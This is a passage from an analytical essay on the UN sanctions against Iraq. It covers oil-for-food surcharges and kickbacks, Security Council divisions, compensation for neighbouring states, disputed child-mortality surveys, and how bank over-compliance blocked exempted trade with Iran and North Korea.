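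Iraq also took money outside the UN account. From autumn 2000 it demanded a secret surcharge of 10 to 30 cents on each barrel, which buyers paid into Iraqi accounts in Jordan and Lebanon or in cash at Iraqi embassies. Kickbacks on imports brought in far more. Iraq began with inflated transport fees in mid-1999 and a year later asked nearly every supplier for ten percent of the contract. A company with $1 million of goods to sell could write a contract for $1.1 million, pay $100,000 to Iraq, and recover it when the UN account, which held Iraq's oil revenue, paid the full price.

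| Illicit income | Iraq Survey Group, early 1990s to 2003 | Volcker inquiry, oil-for-food contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Trade agreements with Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Egypt | over $7.5 billion | not in this total |
| Kickbacks on imports | about $2 billion | over $1.5 billion |
| Oil smuggling for cash | $990 million | not in this total |
| Surcharges on oil | $230 million | $228.8 million |
| Total | over $11 billion | $1.8 billion |

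The two investigations agree closely on surcharges, as expected given that both used Iraq's oil-ministry records. Most of the illicit money came from trade agreements with nearby governments, some of them American allies. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2007), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that investigators questioned why, for ten years, members of the sanctions committee, including the United States, did not stop Iraq's oil sales outside the programme.

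Volcker's team linked surcharges to the contracts of 139 companies and kickbacks to those of 2,253, though it stressed that an agent or a later buyer may have paid without the company's knowledge. Its case studies include AWB, Australia's wheat exporter, as well as DaimlerChrysler, Volvo and companies in the Siemens group. So the companies involved also came from countries that supported the embargo, such as Australia, which went on to join the 2003 invasion.

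The surcharges also reduced Iraq's political leverage. When Iraq asked for a surcharge of 50 cents a barrel at the end of 2000, its regular customers stopped buying. Over the next few months, four trading companies, Bayoil, Taurus, Glencore and Vitol, financed more than 60 percent of Iraq's exports, largely through intermediaries in Liechtenstein, Italy, Malaysia and Switzerland. All four deny knowingly paying surcharges. French companies' oil trade with Iraq fell sharply, so Iraq was earning cash in a way that hurt a country it had been trying to win over. It gave up the surcharges in autumn 2002, after some members of the sanctions committee insisted on setting oil prices retroactively, which made Iraqi oil less attractive to buyers.

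### Flights to Baghdad and the fight over "smart sanctions"

Baghdad's international airport reopened in August 2000, and Russian and French planes carrying delegations and relief goods landed there within weeks. The United States and Britain argued that such flights needed the sanctions committee's approval, but France argued that it only had to notify the committee, and did not wait for an answer. Planes from Jordan and other Arab countries followed. Each landing made the next one easier, though the cargo itself hardly mattered. Lynch had warned that year that if one important state defected, others would rush to secure their share of the trade.

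The new Bush administration tried to reverse the trend in 2001 with what it called smart sanctions. "Smart sanctions are meant to rescue the sanctions, not to abandon them," Secretary of State Colin Powell said that March. The main complaint about the existing system was that a member of the sanctions committee could put individual contracts for Iraq's purchases on hold. By the end of May, American and British holds were blocking contracts worth $3.7 billion, Lynch reported in MERIP. Under the new plan, UN staff would approve ordinary civilian goods, and the committee would review only goods on a list of those with possible military uses. The UN would keep control of Iraq's oil money, and neighbouring states would help stop smuggling.

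Iraq halted its oil exports on 4 June in protest. Russia's foreign minister said on 25 June that his country could not allow the plan to pass, and the next day Russia complained in the Council that the plan would perpetuate sanctions instead of moving towards ending them. France wanted a shorter list, fewer UN staff and permission for foreign companies to invest in Iraqi oil. Iraq criticised France more fiercely than it criticised any other country, probably because a French compromise could have reunited the Council. In July the Council gave up on the plan and extended the oil-for-food programme unchanged.

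The Council unanimously adopted most of the same reform in May 2002, in resolution 1409. Suppliers could now send civilian goods without committee review unless the goods appeared on a new list of items with possible military uses. This fixed the part of the system that had caused most of the daily quarrels, but the resolution set no date for ending sanctions and did not open Iraq's oil fields to foreign investors. Council members still disagreed on what Iraq could do to end the embargo.

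### How much of this was about money?

Vouchers cannot explain how the split started, because France, Russia and China were already at odds with the United States and Britain by 1994, more than two years before oil-for-food exports began. The *Report on Oil Allocations Granted to the Russian Presidential Council* (2005), from a US Senate subcommittee, found that Iraq steered oil to the three countries because it believed they already supported its campaign against sanctions. The vouchers may have helped sustain that support.

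They were also worth less than their headline totals suggest. Iraq sold 3.4 billion barrels for $64.2 billion, or about $19 a barrel, so the Russian share of $19.3 billion comes to roughly a billion barrels. At 10 to 35 cents a barrel, the premiums would have been worth between $100 million and $360 million over six years, at most a twentieth of the debt. This excludes what Russian companies earned by selling goods to Iraq. A few hundred thousand dollars can matter a great deal to the politician who receives it, but it seems a small sum to buy a permanent member's foreign policy.

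Debts and oil fields are a better explanation, because France and Russia had these interests before the open break. According to Clawson, by 1999 Iraq had signed field agreements with French, Russian and Chinese companies but none with British or Dutch ones. These agreements were worth nothing until sanctions ended, whereas vouchers paid only while Iraq was selling oil under the UN system. Russia's refusal of the reform in 2001 fits an interest in the fields much better than an interest in vouchers, since the reform would have left oil-for-food in place. Dodge (2001) pointed out in *Iraq* that the reform did nothing for governments that wanted their debts repaid or their companies drilling. He suspected that the United States might be holding back access to the fields as a bargaining chip.

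However, Iraq gave the contracts to countries it considered friendly, so companies from dissenting countries would have held most of them even if the contracts had influenced nobody.

The main rival explanation is that France and Russia stopped believing, with good reason, that the United States would ever lift sanctions while Saddam Hussein ruled. Graham-Brown found that American officials in 1995 were willing to keep sanctions even if this plainly changed the conditions for lifting them. The United States publicly demanded a new government in 1997, and the three countries abstained together that October. Their 1999 proposals dealt largely with how relief would begin and who could stop it, as one would expect from governments that doubted American promises. But this explanation is hard to separate from the commercial one, because an oil field under permanent sanctions is worth nothing, so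 anyone who held a field contract had a financial reason to care whether Washington would honor resolution 687.

Anger at the bombing of December 1998 probably explains why the dispute became so hard to settle, though it came too late to explain the abstentions of 1997. The Council had condemned Iraq unanimously only a month before the attack. Afterwards it took a year to agree on new inspections, and did so without the support of three permanent members.

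Humanitarian concern is the hardest motive to judge. The embargo's effect on Iraqi children had turned public opinion against it in many countries, and two heads of the UN relief effort in Iraq, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in protest. Russia's rejection of the 2001 plan, which would have let in most civilian goods, may suggest that relief was not its first aim, though a sincere critic could also have opposed the plan. Dodge noted that Baghdad's food markets were already well stocked and that many people couldn't afford the prices, so faster imports might have changed little. France mixed humanitarian and commercial motives, asking for oil investment and fewer controls on civilian goods in the same negotiation.

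Commerce probably explains why France and Russia lost patience earlier than Britain did, while American policy explains why their impatience hardened in 1997 and 1998. In the repeated game, Iraq raised the cost of enforcement c by offering more trade, and the security benefit s fell for governments that thought Iraq was nearly disarmed. There is less evidence on China, which received the smallest share of vouchers of the three. Lynch attributed China's greater outspokenness in 2001 to worsening relations with the United States.

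### Whether the weakened embargo still contained Iraq

Saddam Hussein said in January 2000 that the Council would never lift the embargo, which "will corrode by itself". He was largely right about the trade restrictions. Lopez and Cortright argue that the embargo nevertheless achieved its most important purpose to the end, keeping Iraq from rebuilding its weapons programmes and army. In *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq* (1999), they had called for suspending economic sanctions, arguing that these had achieved their aims and now did more harm than good. The two positions are compatible if an arms embargo can survive without a general ban on trade.

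They first cite the oil revenue that sanctions denied Iraq, up to $250 billion by the highest estimates. Its illegal income from 1997 to 2002 was about $10 billion. Iraq's military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. They also describe a search for weapons parts that continued despite the quarrels at the UN. A multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 ships over ten years, and in 1995 American officers intercepted 115 missile gyroscopes in Jordan on their way to Iraq. The aluminium tubes that the United States later cited in its case for war never reached Iraq either.

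Much of this evidence comes from the years before the embargo weakened. Military spending collapsed when Iraq could sell almost no oil, and the gyroscopes were stopped while UN inspectors were still in the country. The best evidence for the later period is the weakness of Iraq's army and weapons programmes in 2003, which was only partly due to sanctions. *Regime Finance and Procurement* reports that Iraq's purchases of conventional arms and of goods related to banned weapons grew steadily from 1999, with help from foreign companies and some foreign governments. The embargo therefore still held Iraq back in 2003, but its effect was probably shrinking each year.

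Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official who had supported the war, argued in 2004 that containment would not have lasted much longer. Lopez and Cortright counter that the 2002 reform, Resolution 1409, had made containment sustainable because the Council had again agreed on what it wanted to stop. The resolution had been in force for only ten months when the invasion began, too short a time to show who was right.

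## What sanctions cost neighbouring states, and attempts to compensate them

While Russia and France hoped to earn money in Iraq after the embargo, Jordan and Turkey lost income they already had there when it began. Diplomats call such countries frontline states, neighbours or close trading partners of the target that lose unusually much by enforcing sanctions. The embargo could not hold without Iraq's neighbours, because a naval force could search ships in the Gulf but only the neighbours could stop lorries and pipelines. Rich governments gave some of them generous aid for about a year. After that, the Security Council mostly let them trade with Iraq.

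### Why the losses were so uneven

Jordan bought Iraqi oil on easy terms, depended on Iraq as an export market and handled Iraqi cargo at its port of Aqaba. Iraq also owed it money. Turkey lost the fees it charged on Iraqi oil piped across its territory to the Mediterranean. Syria had less to lose in 1990 because it had sided with Iran against Iraq and had closed its pipeline from Iraq in 1982. By the early 2000s, British intelligence estimated that trade with Iraq was equal to about a fifth of Jordan's national product and a tenth of Syria's.

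The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Prepared Pursuant to the Note by the President* (1993) separates losses that recur every year, such as higher fuel bills for a country that relied on cheap oil, from those that happen once, such as a builder's cancelled contract. Recurring losses shrink as exporters find other customers, so the total depends heavily on how many years one counts. The report also warns against counting gross sales as losses. If a country loses $100 million of exports but no longer imports the $40 million of parts that went into them, it has lost $60 million in foreign exchange.

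Enforcing sanctions can also become more expensive over time, as it did for Syria. In 2000 Iraq offered Syria oil at about $6 a barrel below the UN price. Syria had not been buying this oil in 1990, so a compensation claim based on its past trade would not have covered the cost of refusing the offer.

### Article 50 and the 21 applications

Under Article 50 of the UN Charter, a state that faces "special economic problems" from carrying out Security Council measures has a right to consult the Council about a solution, but no right to payment. In 1967 Portugal asked for compensation for Mozambique, then its colony, over the sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, but the Council took no action. The Council did more for Zambia. In 1973 it sent a mission to work out what new transport routes the country needed, and donors fully covered that year's capital costs. UN members later complained repeatedly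 that the aid to Zambia was too small.

The resolution that imposed the Iraq embargo did not mention Article 50, but 21 states soon invoked it, far more than under any earlier sanctions. The applicants included Jordan, Syria, India, Bangladesh, the Philippines, Poland, Bulgaria and Uruguay, but not Turkey or Egypt. Together, the 21 states estimated their losses at more than $30 billion.

The Security Council's sanctions committee considered Jordan's case first, and by mid-September 1990 it had recognised that the country's difficulties were unique. The Secretary-General sent Jean Ripert, a former senior UN official, to assess the damage, and then asked every foreign minister for help. A working group heard the other twenty cases, taking written submissions and a presentation from each government, but acknowledged that it lacked the resources and expertise to analyse them in depth.

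The committee gave all twenty much the same answer. It recognised an urgent need, appealed to all states for assistance, and invited UN agencies and development banks to review their programmes, but no government had to pay anything. In March 1991 the 21 applicants complained jointly that the response was not "commensurate with the urgent needs" of their countries, and in April the Council issued "a solemn appeal".

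### Who paid, and why the money stopped

Most of the money came through a separate body, the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group, which President George H. W. Bush set up in September 1990. GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991), a report by the US government's auditors, found that the European Commission and 24 countries had pledged about $16.2 billion through it and paid about $10.6 billion by October 1991. The aid consisted of grants, cheap loans and goods.

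Conahan (1991), in *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, gave Congress a breakdown of the $8.9 billion paid by 10 May. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had provided about three-quarters of it, the European Community and its members $1.2 billion, and Japan $0.8 billion. About two-thirds had gone to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. The rest had gone to countries such as Bangladesh, Lebanon, Pakistan and Syria, and almost all of it came from the Gulf monarchies.

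Donors do not appear to have allocated this aid according to losses. Egypt and Turkey had filed no claim under Article 50, but both were valuable partners in the war. The United States separately cancelled $7 billion of Egyptian debt. Jordan, which stayed out of the war coalition, received about $1.3 billion between 1990 and 1992, plus $1.2 billion in debt relief.

Donors paid quickly while they needed a coalition for the war. MEES's *Gulf Crisis Committee Has Paid Out $8.3mn* (1991) reported on 18 March, less than three weeks after the fighting stopped, that $8.3 billion had been paid (the headline says million in error). That was nearly four-fifths of what donors had paid by October, and it arrived within about six months of the Group's creation. The pledges covered only 1990 and 1991, and many of the same governments were also giving the United States $54 billion towards the war. Once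 Iraqi troops had left Kuwait, donors had less reason to keep paying, although the embargo stayed in place.

The UN Development Programme had the same experience on a smaller scale. It put up to $4 million into a task force for the affected countries and in December 1991 asked donors for more. Donors welcomed the idea but offered no money, and the task force closed two months later. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund did increase their lending, but the countries had to repay it, and the United Nations could not tell how much of the assistance they would have received anyway.

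The repeated game shows why brief aid has little effect. If donors pay a state an amount a in every year that it enforces, the most trade it will give up rises from δs to δs + a. With s = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit without aid is 9, so a frontline state that gives up trade worth 12 needs at least 3 every year. A single payment of 3 buys one year of enforcement, after which the state has the same reason to leave that it had before the payment.

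The UN Compensation Commission paid for damage that Iraq caused by invading and occupying Kuwait. It did not cover losses from the Council's sanctions, for which the frontline states wanted a fund, such as those of a Jordanian exporter who lost customers because Jordan obeyed the embargo. Unlike the Coordination Group, the Commission had a steady income, which came from a 30 percent share of Iraq's oil revenue, later reduced to 25 percent. By May 2004 it had awarded $48 billion, according to the Iraq Survey Group.

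### Letting the neighbours trade

Iraq sold oil to nearby governments under trade protocols, which were written agreements, outside UN control, on quantities, prices and methods of payment. The Iraq Survey Group estimated what Iraq earned from each:

| Buyer | Period | Iraq's earnings | How the buyer paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 1991–2003 | $4.4 billion | Almost entirely in credit |
| Syria | June 2000–March 2003 | $2.8 billion | 60% credit, 40% cash |
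| Turkey | July 2000–February 2003 | $710 million | 70% credit, 30% cash |
| Egypt | August 2001–June 2002 | $33 million | 60% credit, 40% cash |

The figures for Syria, Turkey and Egypt are based largely on records from Iraq's oil ministry. The Jordanian figure is rougher because the investigators lacked complete data and relied partly on the trade levels the two governments had announced.

Under this credit arrangement, Jordan paid for oil into an account at its own central bank, and Iraq could spend the balance on goods from Jordan or on goods re-exported through it. Jordan kept its fuel supply and its export customer, but Iraq did not repay its debts. From 1991 to 1995 Iraq bought about $400 million of goods a year this way. Additional Jordanian lending funded half of these purchases, raising Iraq's debt to Jordan by $1 billion and giving Jordan even more reason to want Iraq's government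 solvent.

In May 1991, only weeks after the Council's appeal, the sanctions committee "took note" of Jordan's imports of Iraqi oil, neither approving nor condemning them. The committee had found little money for Jordan, so it could hardly insist that the country stop buying the oil. This cost donors little but damaged the embargo. The Iraq Survey Group judged that the Jordanian trade enabled Saddam Hussein's government to survive financially until oil-for-food began in December 1996.

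Replacing Iraq's purchases in Jordan for those five years would have cost about $2 billion, less than a fifth of what the Coordination Group had paid out by October 1991. Jordan would also have needed help paying for more expensive oil, though it could have found other buyers for some of its exports. Donors could probably have afforded to compensate Jordan, and seem to have chosen not to.

The committee took no such note of Turkey's trade, but the United States protected it. The Congressional Research Service records that successive administrations issued yearly waivers exempting Turkey and Jordan from American penalties for breaking the UN oil embargo. MEED's *Financing a weapons programme* cites political reasons for this tolerance. American and British aircraft patrolled northern Iraq from Turkish bases, and Jordan presented itself as a moderate go-between with the West. Turkey, like Syria,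 received a discount of about $6 a barrel. On the 54,000 barrels a day that Iraq agreed to supply in 2000, the discount would have been worth nearly $120 million a year. Most of that probably went to the four Turkish companies with contracts, which were not necessarily the businesses that the embargo had hurt.

Syria's trade began when Iraq was already recovering. The two governments negotiated their protocol in May 2000, and that autumn Iraq announced that it would repair the old pipeline. A European diplomat told Lauria (2000), a reporter for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, that the Council tended to ignore oil smuggled to "pro-Western Jordan and Turkey" but might not ignore smuggling with Syria. The Council had reasons besides alliances to treat Syria differently. The Syrian protocol earned Iraq about $1 billion a year over its life, nearly three times the yearly average for Jordan. Syria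 was also more willing than any other neighbour to let military goods cross its territory, and the Iraq Survey Group lists the Syrian government among those that directly supported or endorsed conventional arms deals with Iraq.

But the Council did not punish Syria either. In January 2002, while still buying Iraqi oil, Syria took an elected seat on the Council and with it a seat on the sanctions committee. The neighbours' treatment differed only in that the committee had taken note of Jordan's purchases, the United States had granted waivers to Jordan and Turkey, and Syria had drawn complaints. After ten years of exceptions for friendly neighbours, Washington could not easily present Syria's purchases as a breach of a rule that everyone else obeyed.

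The reform that the United States and Britain proposed in 2001 would have legalised some of this trade. MERIP reported that a British draft let states bordering Iraq buy 150,000 barrels of oil a day if they ended smuggling. If that was a joint limit, Jordan's imports and Turkey's agreed purchases would have used it up, leaving nothing for Syria. Turkey was the only frontline state to support the plan, and its support was conditional. Iraq had threatened to punish neighbours that cooperated, and it could do so by cutting off their cheap oil. The tolerated trade had therefore given Iraq leverage over the states that were supposed to enforce the sanctions. Strong Arab public opposition to the embargo also discouraged Jordan from cooperating.

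### The case for a permanent fund

In 1993, several governments urged the UN to create a standing fund for states harmed by enforcing sanctions. Some wanted every UN member to contribute in the same proportions as for peacekeeping. The fund would have compensated governments and private firms for lost trade, lost remittances, the cost of bringing workers home, and higher energy prices. Supporters had a good argument that the fund was fair, because every state benefits when sanctions restrain an aggressor, while a few neighbours bear most of the cost.

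Opponents replied that states are not entitled to payment for meeting their obligations under the Charter. They also feared that the Council would be paralysed if it had to find the money before imposing sanctions. This second objection is a serious one against full compensation, since the Iraq applicants alone claimed over $30 billion, but it is weaker against a fund with a fixed budget.

Claims would have needed checking, because governments estimated their own losses and the embargo's effects were hard to separate from those of the war, such as the jump in oil prices and the flight of migrant workers. The Compensation Commission's record gives some idea of how far claims may have exceeded actual losses. By May 2004 the Commission had ruled on claims of $266 billion and awarded 18 percent of that amount, although a claim can fail on legal grounds without being inflated.

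Voluntary appeals to help states hurt by sanctions do badly when donors are not trying to win a war. In 1993, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked all states to help six countries hurt by sanctions on Yugoslavia. By November, eleven states had replied, and four of them (Antigua and Barbuda, Ecuador, Malawi and Nigeria) said they could not afford to help. Donor fatigue is therefore a stronger reason to set up a fund with compulsory contributions than to reject one.

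The hardest problem is deciding which states to pay. Most of the 21 applicants would probably have complied anyway, and Iraq's survival did not depend on whether Uruguay or the Seychelles complied. A fund that paid in proportion to losses would have sent much of its money to states where it made no difference to the embargo. A fund that paid only the states best placed to break the embargo would have rewarded them for that power, and poorer countries with real losses would have objected.

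Governments did not settle how to compensate neighbouring states. Bulgaria, which had applied under Article 50 over the sanctions on Iraq, Yugoslavia and Libya, was still asking for a permanent mechanism in October 1999, the United Nations (1999) reported. In the same debate, Viet Nam called for a relief fund, according to United Nations records. The United Nations (2000) summarised an expert group's more modest proposals. The Secretariat would monitor how sanctions affected third states and help those states apply for consultations, and a special representative would look into the worst cases.

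For the Iraq sanctions, a smaller scheme would have made more sense than a general fund. Donors could have paid Jordan, and perhaps Turkey, each year for as long as they kept their borders closed to forbidden trade. This might not have kept Syria out of the oil trade, which by 2000 was worth far more to it than anything it had lost in 1990. Donors would also have needed someone to check that lorries had stopped carrying forbidden goods.

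## Civilian harm, humanitarian exemptions and over-compliance

Sanctions also harm people in the target country, most of whom have no say over its weapons. Their hardship weakens enforcement only indirectly, as aid workers and researchers report it, officials resign, and voters in the enforcing states object. Governments then tend to seek exemptions for food, medicine and relief work, because an exemption is easier to defend than either the hardship or a repeal. But trade in exempted goods still requires buyers and bank accounts, and the target's government controls many of the buyers. Iraq's government used that control to gain money and influence. In Iran and North Korea, the larger problem was that banks refused to handle trade the sanctions allowed, which lawyers call over-compliance.

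### Relief for Iraq and the contracts on hold

Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food when the embargo began (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*). The embargo allowed medicine and, in emergencies, food, but Iraq could pay for little of either once it stopped selling oil. The government started rationing food at once. Sarah Graham-Brown wrote in MERIP in 2000 that the rations were meagre and low in protein but may have prevented mass starvation. The 1991 war then damaged the country's power stations and waterworks.

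The Council's remedy was the oil-for-food programme, which it created in April 1995 through resolution 986. Graham-Brown argues that the programme's sponsors acted mainly because they feared other Council members would otherwise call for an end to sanctions. Marc Lynch, also in MERIP, calls the programme the most important American concession to international opinion. Iraq objected to UN control of the money and refused the programme for more than a year. By the time the programme closed in November 2003, it had delivered about $31 billion worth of supplies, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Fact Sheet*.

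The British minister Peter Hain told Parliament that members of the sanctions committee had about $2.2 billion worth of contracts on hold in early November 2000 (Hansard, 2000). By March 2002 the total had reached $5.27 billion. The United Nations' *Weekly Update* (2002) classed about $4.6 billion of that as humanitarian supplies and the rest as oil equipment. Committee members told Reuters that the United States had placed nearly all the holds (*Washington Blocks*, 2002).

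Members usually cited a missing technical specification or a possible military use as the reason for a hold. UN News reported that one week's new holds included water pumps, generators and laboratory equipment, all of which hospitals as well as armies can use. Tun Myat, who then ran the UN relief effort in Iraq, said in October 2000 that more than 36 percent of the applications for electrical supplies were on hold. He said food and medicine would not improve conditions much unless electricity, water and sanitation were also restored.

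Other problems besides the holds delayed goods. Hain said that Iraqi bureaucracy was delaying $1.1 billion of goods that the committee had already approved. By February 2002 oil revenue had fallen so far that approved orders worth $1.6 billion were waiting for money, and the United Nations calculated that releasing every held contract would have left the programme $6.9 billion short. So, at least that winter, ending the holds would not have brought in $5 billion of goods. The holds still made it easy for Iraq to blame the United States and Britain. Its foreign minister, Naji Sabri, accused them in 2002 of blocking more than 2,000 humanitarian contracts, Dawn reported, although several hundred of these were for the oil industry.

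The programme also strengthened the government it was meant to bypass. The government collected surcharges and kickbacks on the same contracts. GAO's *Observations on the Oil for Food Program and Areas for Investigation* (2004) put these payments at $4.4 billion, more than twice the Volcker inquiry's later figure. Graham-Brown notes that because the government ran the ration system, it could use people's dependence on it to control them politically.

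Denis Halliday resigned as head of the relief effort in 1998, and his successor, Hans von Sponeck, resigned in early 2000. Both men thought oil-for-food was inadequate, which was awkward for the American and British officials who had been citing it as their answer to humanitarian criticism. Von Sponeck wanted the Security Council to decide humanitarian questions separately from arms control, and he repeated this at a US congressional briefing in May 2000. The resignations probably influenced the public more than the Council, where France, Russia and China had been dissenting since 1994.

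### How the child-mortality figures went wrong

The most damaging evidence against the embargo was a set of surveys of child deaths. Most used birth histories, in which interviewers ask a woman when each of her children was born, whether the child is still alive and, if not, at what age the child died. Researchers can work out from enough answers the share of children who died before age five in each past year. They can therefore use a survey from 2004 or 2011 to check what a 1999 survey found about the 1990s.

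| Survey | Who carried it out | Sample | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991 | A team of researchers | 16,076 births, all Iraq | 43 in 1986–90; 128 in January–August 1991 |
| Food and Agriculture Organization, 1995 | Iraqi government field staff | Small, Baghdad only | 33 before sanctions; 245 after |
| UNICEF, 1999 | Iraqi government field staff | 24,000 households, centre and south | 56 in 1984–89; 131 in 1994–99 |
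| Living Conditions Survey, 2004 | Iraq, with UN money and Norwegian advisers | 21,000 households, all Iraq | About 40 in 1995–2000 |
| UNICEF and Iraqi authorities, 2006 | Joint | 18,000 households, all Iraq | About 40 in 1995–2000 |
| UNICEF and Iraqi authorities, 2011 | Joint | 36,000 households, all Iraq | About 40 in 1995–2000 |

The 1995 survey produced an estimate of 567,000 child deaths from sanctions. Sarah Zaidi, who co-authored it, had interviewers return to the Baghdad households in 1996 and 1997, this time with foreign supervisors. Many mothers did not confirm the deaths, and some recorded deaths turned out to be miscarriages or stillbirths. Her correction attracted much less attention than the original estimate.

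UNICEF's 1999 survey looked far more solid. It used a large sample, a tested questionnaire and trained interviewers, who were young women doctors, and an independent panel of experts found no problems with it. In the centre and south, it showed child mortality almost doubling from 59 per 1,000 in 1990 to 116 in 1991, and reaching 142 by 1998. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. But Pacific Standard's *The Iraq Sanctions Myth* points out that UNICEF had again left the interviewing in government territory to Iraqi state employees.

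None of the three later surveys shows the jump. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 results, either during the interviews or when clerks entered the data. They have no direct evidence of how it was done, and UNICEF has not released the data. The later surveys can also undercount deaths, because older women tend to leave out children who died long ago. In 2004 the first results were so low that the organisers sent interviewers back to every household, but the rates were still low. Rigging is still a much more likely explanation than underreporting, because to bring a true rate of 131 down to 40, mothers in three separate surveys would have had to omit about two-thirds of the deaths, mostly from the 1990s.

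Estimates of the death toll differ just as widely. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* contrasts an estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 extra child deaths between 1991 and 1998, based on UNICEF's survey, with one of at most 68,000 between 1991 and 1996, from a working group of the Volcker inquiry. The UN dropped the high figures from its statistics in 2009 without announcing the change. Its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy in 2000–05 rose from 57 years to 70 in one revision. Some campaigners still reject the correction. GICJ's *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime* describes almost daily funerals of children, but such accounts cannot establish a death rate.

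Dyson and Cetorelli also call sanctions a very small part of the troubles that Saddam Hussein brought on Iraq, a claim that goes further than their evidence. Their surveys measure whether children survived, and a family whose children all survived could still have lost its income, clean water and schooling.

### Why a mistaken figure changed policy

Governments on both sides found the high number useful. MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999) described how Iraq's UN representative cited it as proof of genocide, while American and British officials blamed the deaths on Saddam Hussein. They argued about who was responsible and rarely disputed the number. In May 1996 a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, about half a million dead Iraqi children. She answered that the price was worth it and did not question the number. As late as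 2010, Tony Blair told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that removing Saddam Hussein had cut child mortality from 130 per 1,000 to 40.

Nobody had better data at the time. Graham-Brown noted that the Security Council had not built any systematic assessment of civilian effects into the embargo. Any survey in government territory also needed Iraq's permission. The good surveys came only after the 2003 invasion, when the sanctions were over.

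Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, say the debate over Iraqi child deaths was one of the main reasons the sanctions were later redesigned. The timing fits, since UNICEF published its results in August 1999, the Council removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales that December, and civilian goods escaped most committee review in 2002. But resolution 986 came before the first of the false estimates, so real hardship had already forced one large concession. The reforms could also be defended with evidence that no one falsified, such as the state of Iraq's water and power supply.

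Defenders of sanctions usually reply to humanitarian criticism that the target's government causes most of the suffering and exploits it. For Iraq, American and British officials pointed to the Kurdish north, which was under the same embargo but outside Saddam Hussein's control. UNICEF directly supervised the 1999 survey there, which found that mortality fell from 90 per 1,000 in 1989–94 to 72 in 1994–99. The comparison was weaker than it looked because the north received much more aid per person and the figures for the rest of the country were rigged.

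The case against Iraq's government doesn't depend on that comparison. The government stalled oil-for-food, left approved goods undelivered and took kickbacks on relief supplies. Graham-Brown accepts this but holds the enforcing states responsible too, since nobody could have doubted in 1990 that such a government would put its own survival before its people's needs. That seems right. It also means that blaming the target does little to protect a coalition. If reports of dying children make foreign governments want to lift sanctions, the target gains from each death it can attribute to sanctions, whether real or invented. In the repeated game, the target can raise the enforcing states' cost c by letting its own people suffer.

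### Why banks refuse legal payments for Iran

American, European and UN sanctions on Iran have all exempted medicine. Suppose an Iranian importer orders $500,000 of cancer drugs from a European manufacturer, whose bank would charge 0.3 percent, or $1,500, to handle the payment. The bank first has to find out who owns the importer, whether the Iranian bank is on an American blacklist, and whether any of the money will pass through the United States. A few hours of a lawyer's time would use up the fee. The bank could also miss something and be penalized. If the payment carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 billion penalty, the expected loss is $10,000. Even if the checks cost nothing, the fee would cover the expected loss only if the chance of that penalty were below about 1 in 670,000. So the bank declines the payment, which it is legally free to do.

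In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The case was not about medicine, but it showed other banks how large a penalty could be. Official statements that medicine is exempt lower a bank's risk of a penalty but don't raise the fee it earns, which is why they have changed so little. Shipping companies and insurers make similar calculations. The United States made the problem worse in September 2019 by blacklisting Iran's central bank under its counter-terrorism powers. It did not license humanitarian trade with that bank until February 2020.

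There is good evidence that Iranian patients had trouble getting and paying for treatment, but little evidence that the country's death rate rose as a result. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a literature review, reports higher out-of-pocket costs for people with multiple sclerosis and complaints from rehabilitation specialists about the price of artificial limbs. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, finds no clear break in Iran's life expectancy around the major changes in sanctions. He cites a study he co-wrote, which covered 28 indicators over twenty years and found repeated pressure on the supply and price of medicines but no stable link to most major causes of death. Iran makes most of its own medicines, which probably softened the effect, though its factories import many of the ingredients.

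Majdzadeh recommends watching stock-outs, delayed purchases and interrupted treatment, because once life expectancy falls, it is too late to prevent the harm. The World Health Organization commissioned him to develop a tool for such monitoring, so he has an interest in the proposal, but Iraq's experience supports it. Outsiders can also check pharmacy stocks and payment refusals more easily than a death rate that the target's own officials report.

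In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to remove obstacles to Iran's imports of medicine, medical devices and food. The order gave governments that already opposed the American sanctions a legal argument against them. The United States replied that these goods were exempt, but payments for them still did not go through.

Switzerland and the United States tried to solve the payment problem directly. Under the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement, which opened in February 2020, Swiss exporters of food and medicine gave the authorities detailed information on their Iranian customers, and the US Treasury assured the participating bank that it could process the payments. A trial in January had covered about €2.3 million of cancer and transplant drugs, less than a day's worth of Iran's medicine imports, which run to about a billion dollars a year. Few transactions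 followed. The arrangement reduced the bank's risk, but Iran still had to get money to Switzerland, and banks in other countries were refusing to release much of the money it held abroad.

*Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, argues that humanitarian safeguards often fail, and repeats this concern about the UN sanctions on Iran restored in September 2025. Those sanctions also exempt medicine, so any new shortage would most likely come from banks refusing permitted payments and from a weaker Iranian currency making all imports more expensive.

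### Case-by-case exemptions for North Korea

The 2017 sanctions banned the sale of machinery, vehicles and most metal goods to North Korea, with no standing exception for relief. An aid agency importing a water pump or a sterilizer must first apply to the sanctions committee. The application lists every item, with the quantity, supplier, route and intended recipients, and a question from any member can hold up the whole application. In 2018 some approvals took months. Exemptions at first lasted only six months, so one could expire before a delayed shipment arrived. The committee issued clearer guidance in August 2018 and later extended the period to nine months.

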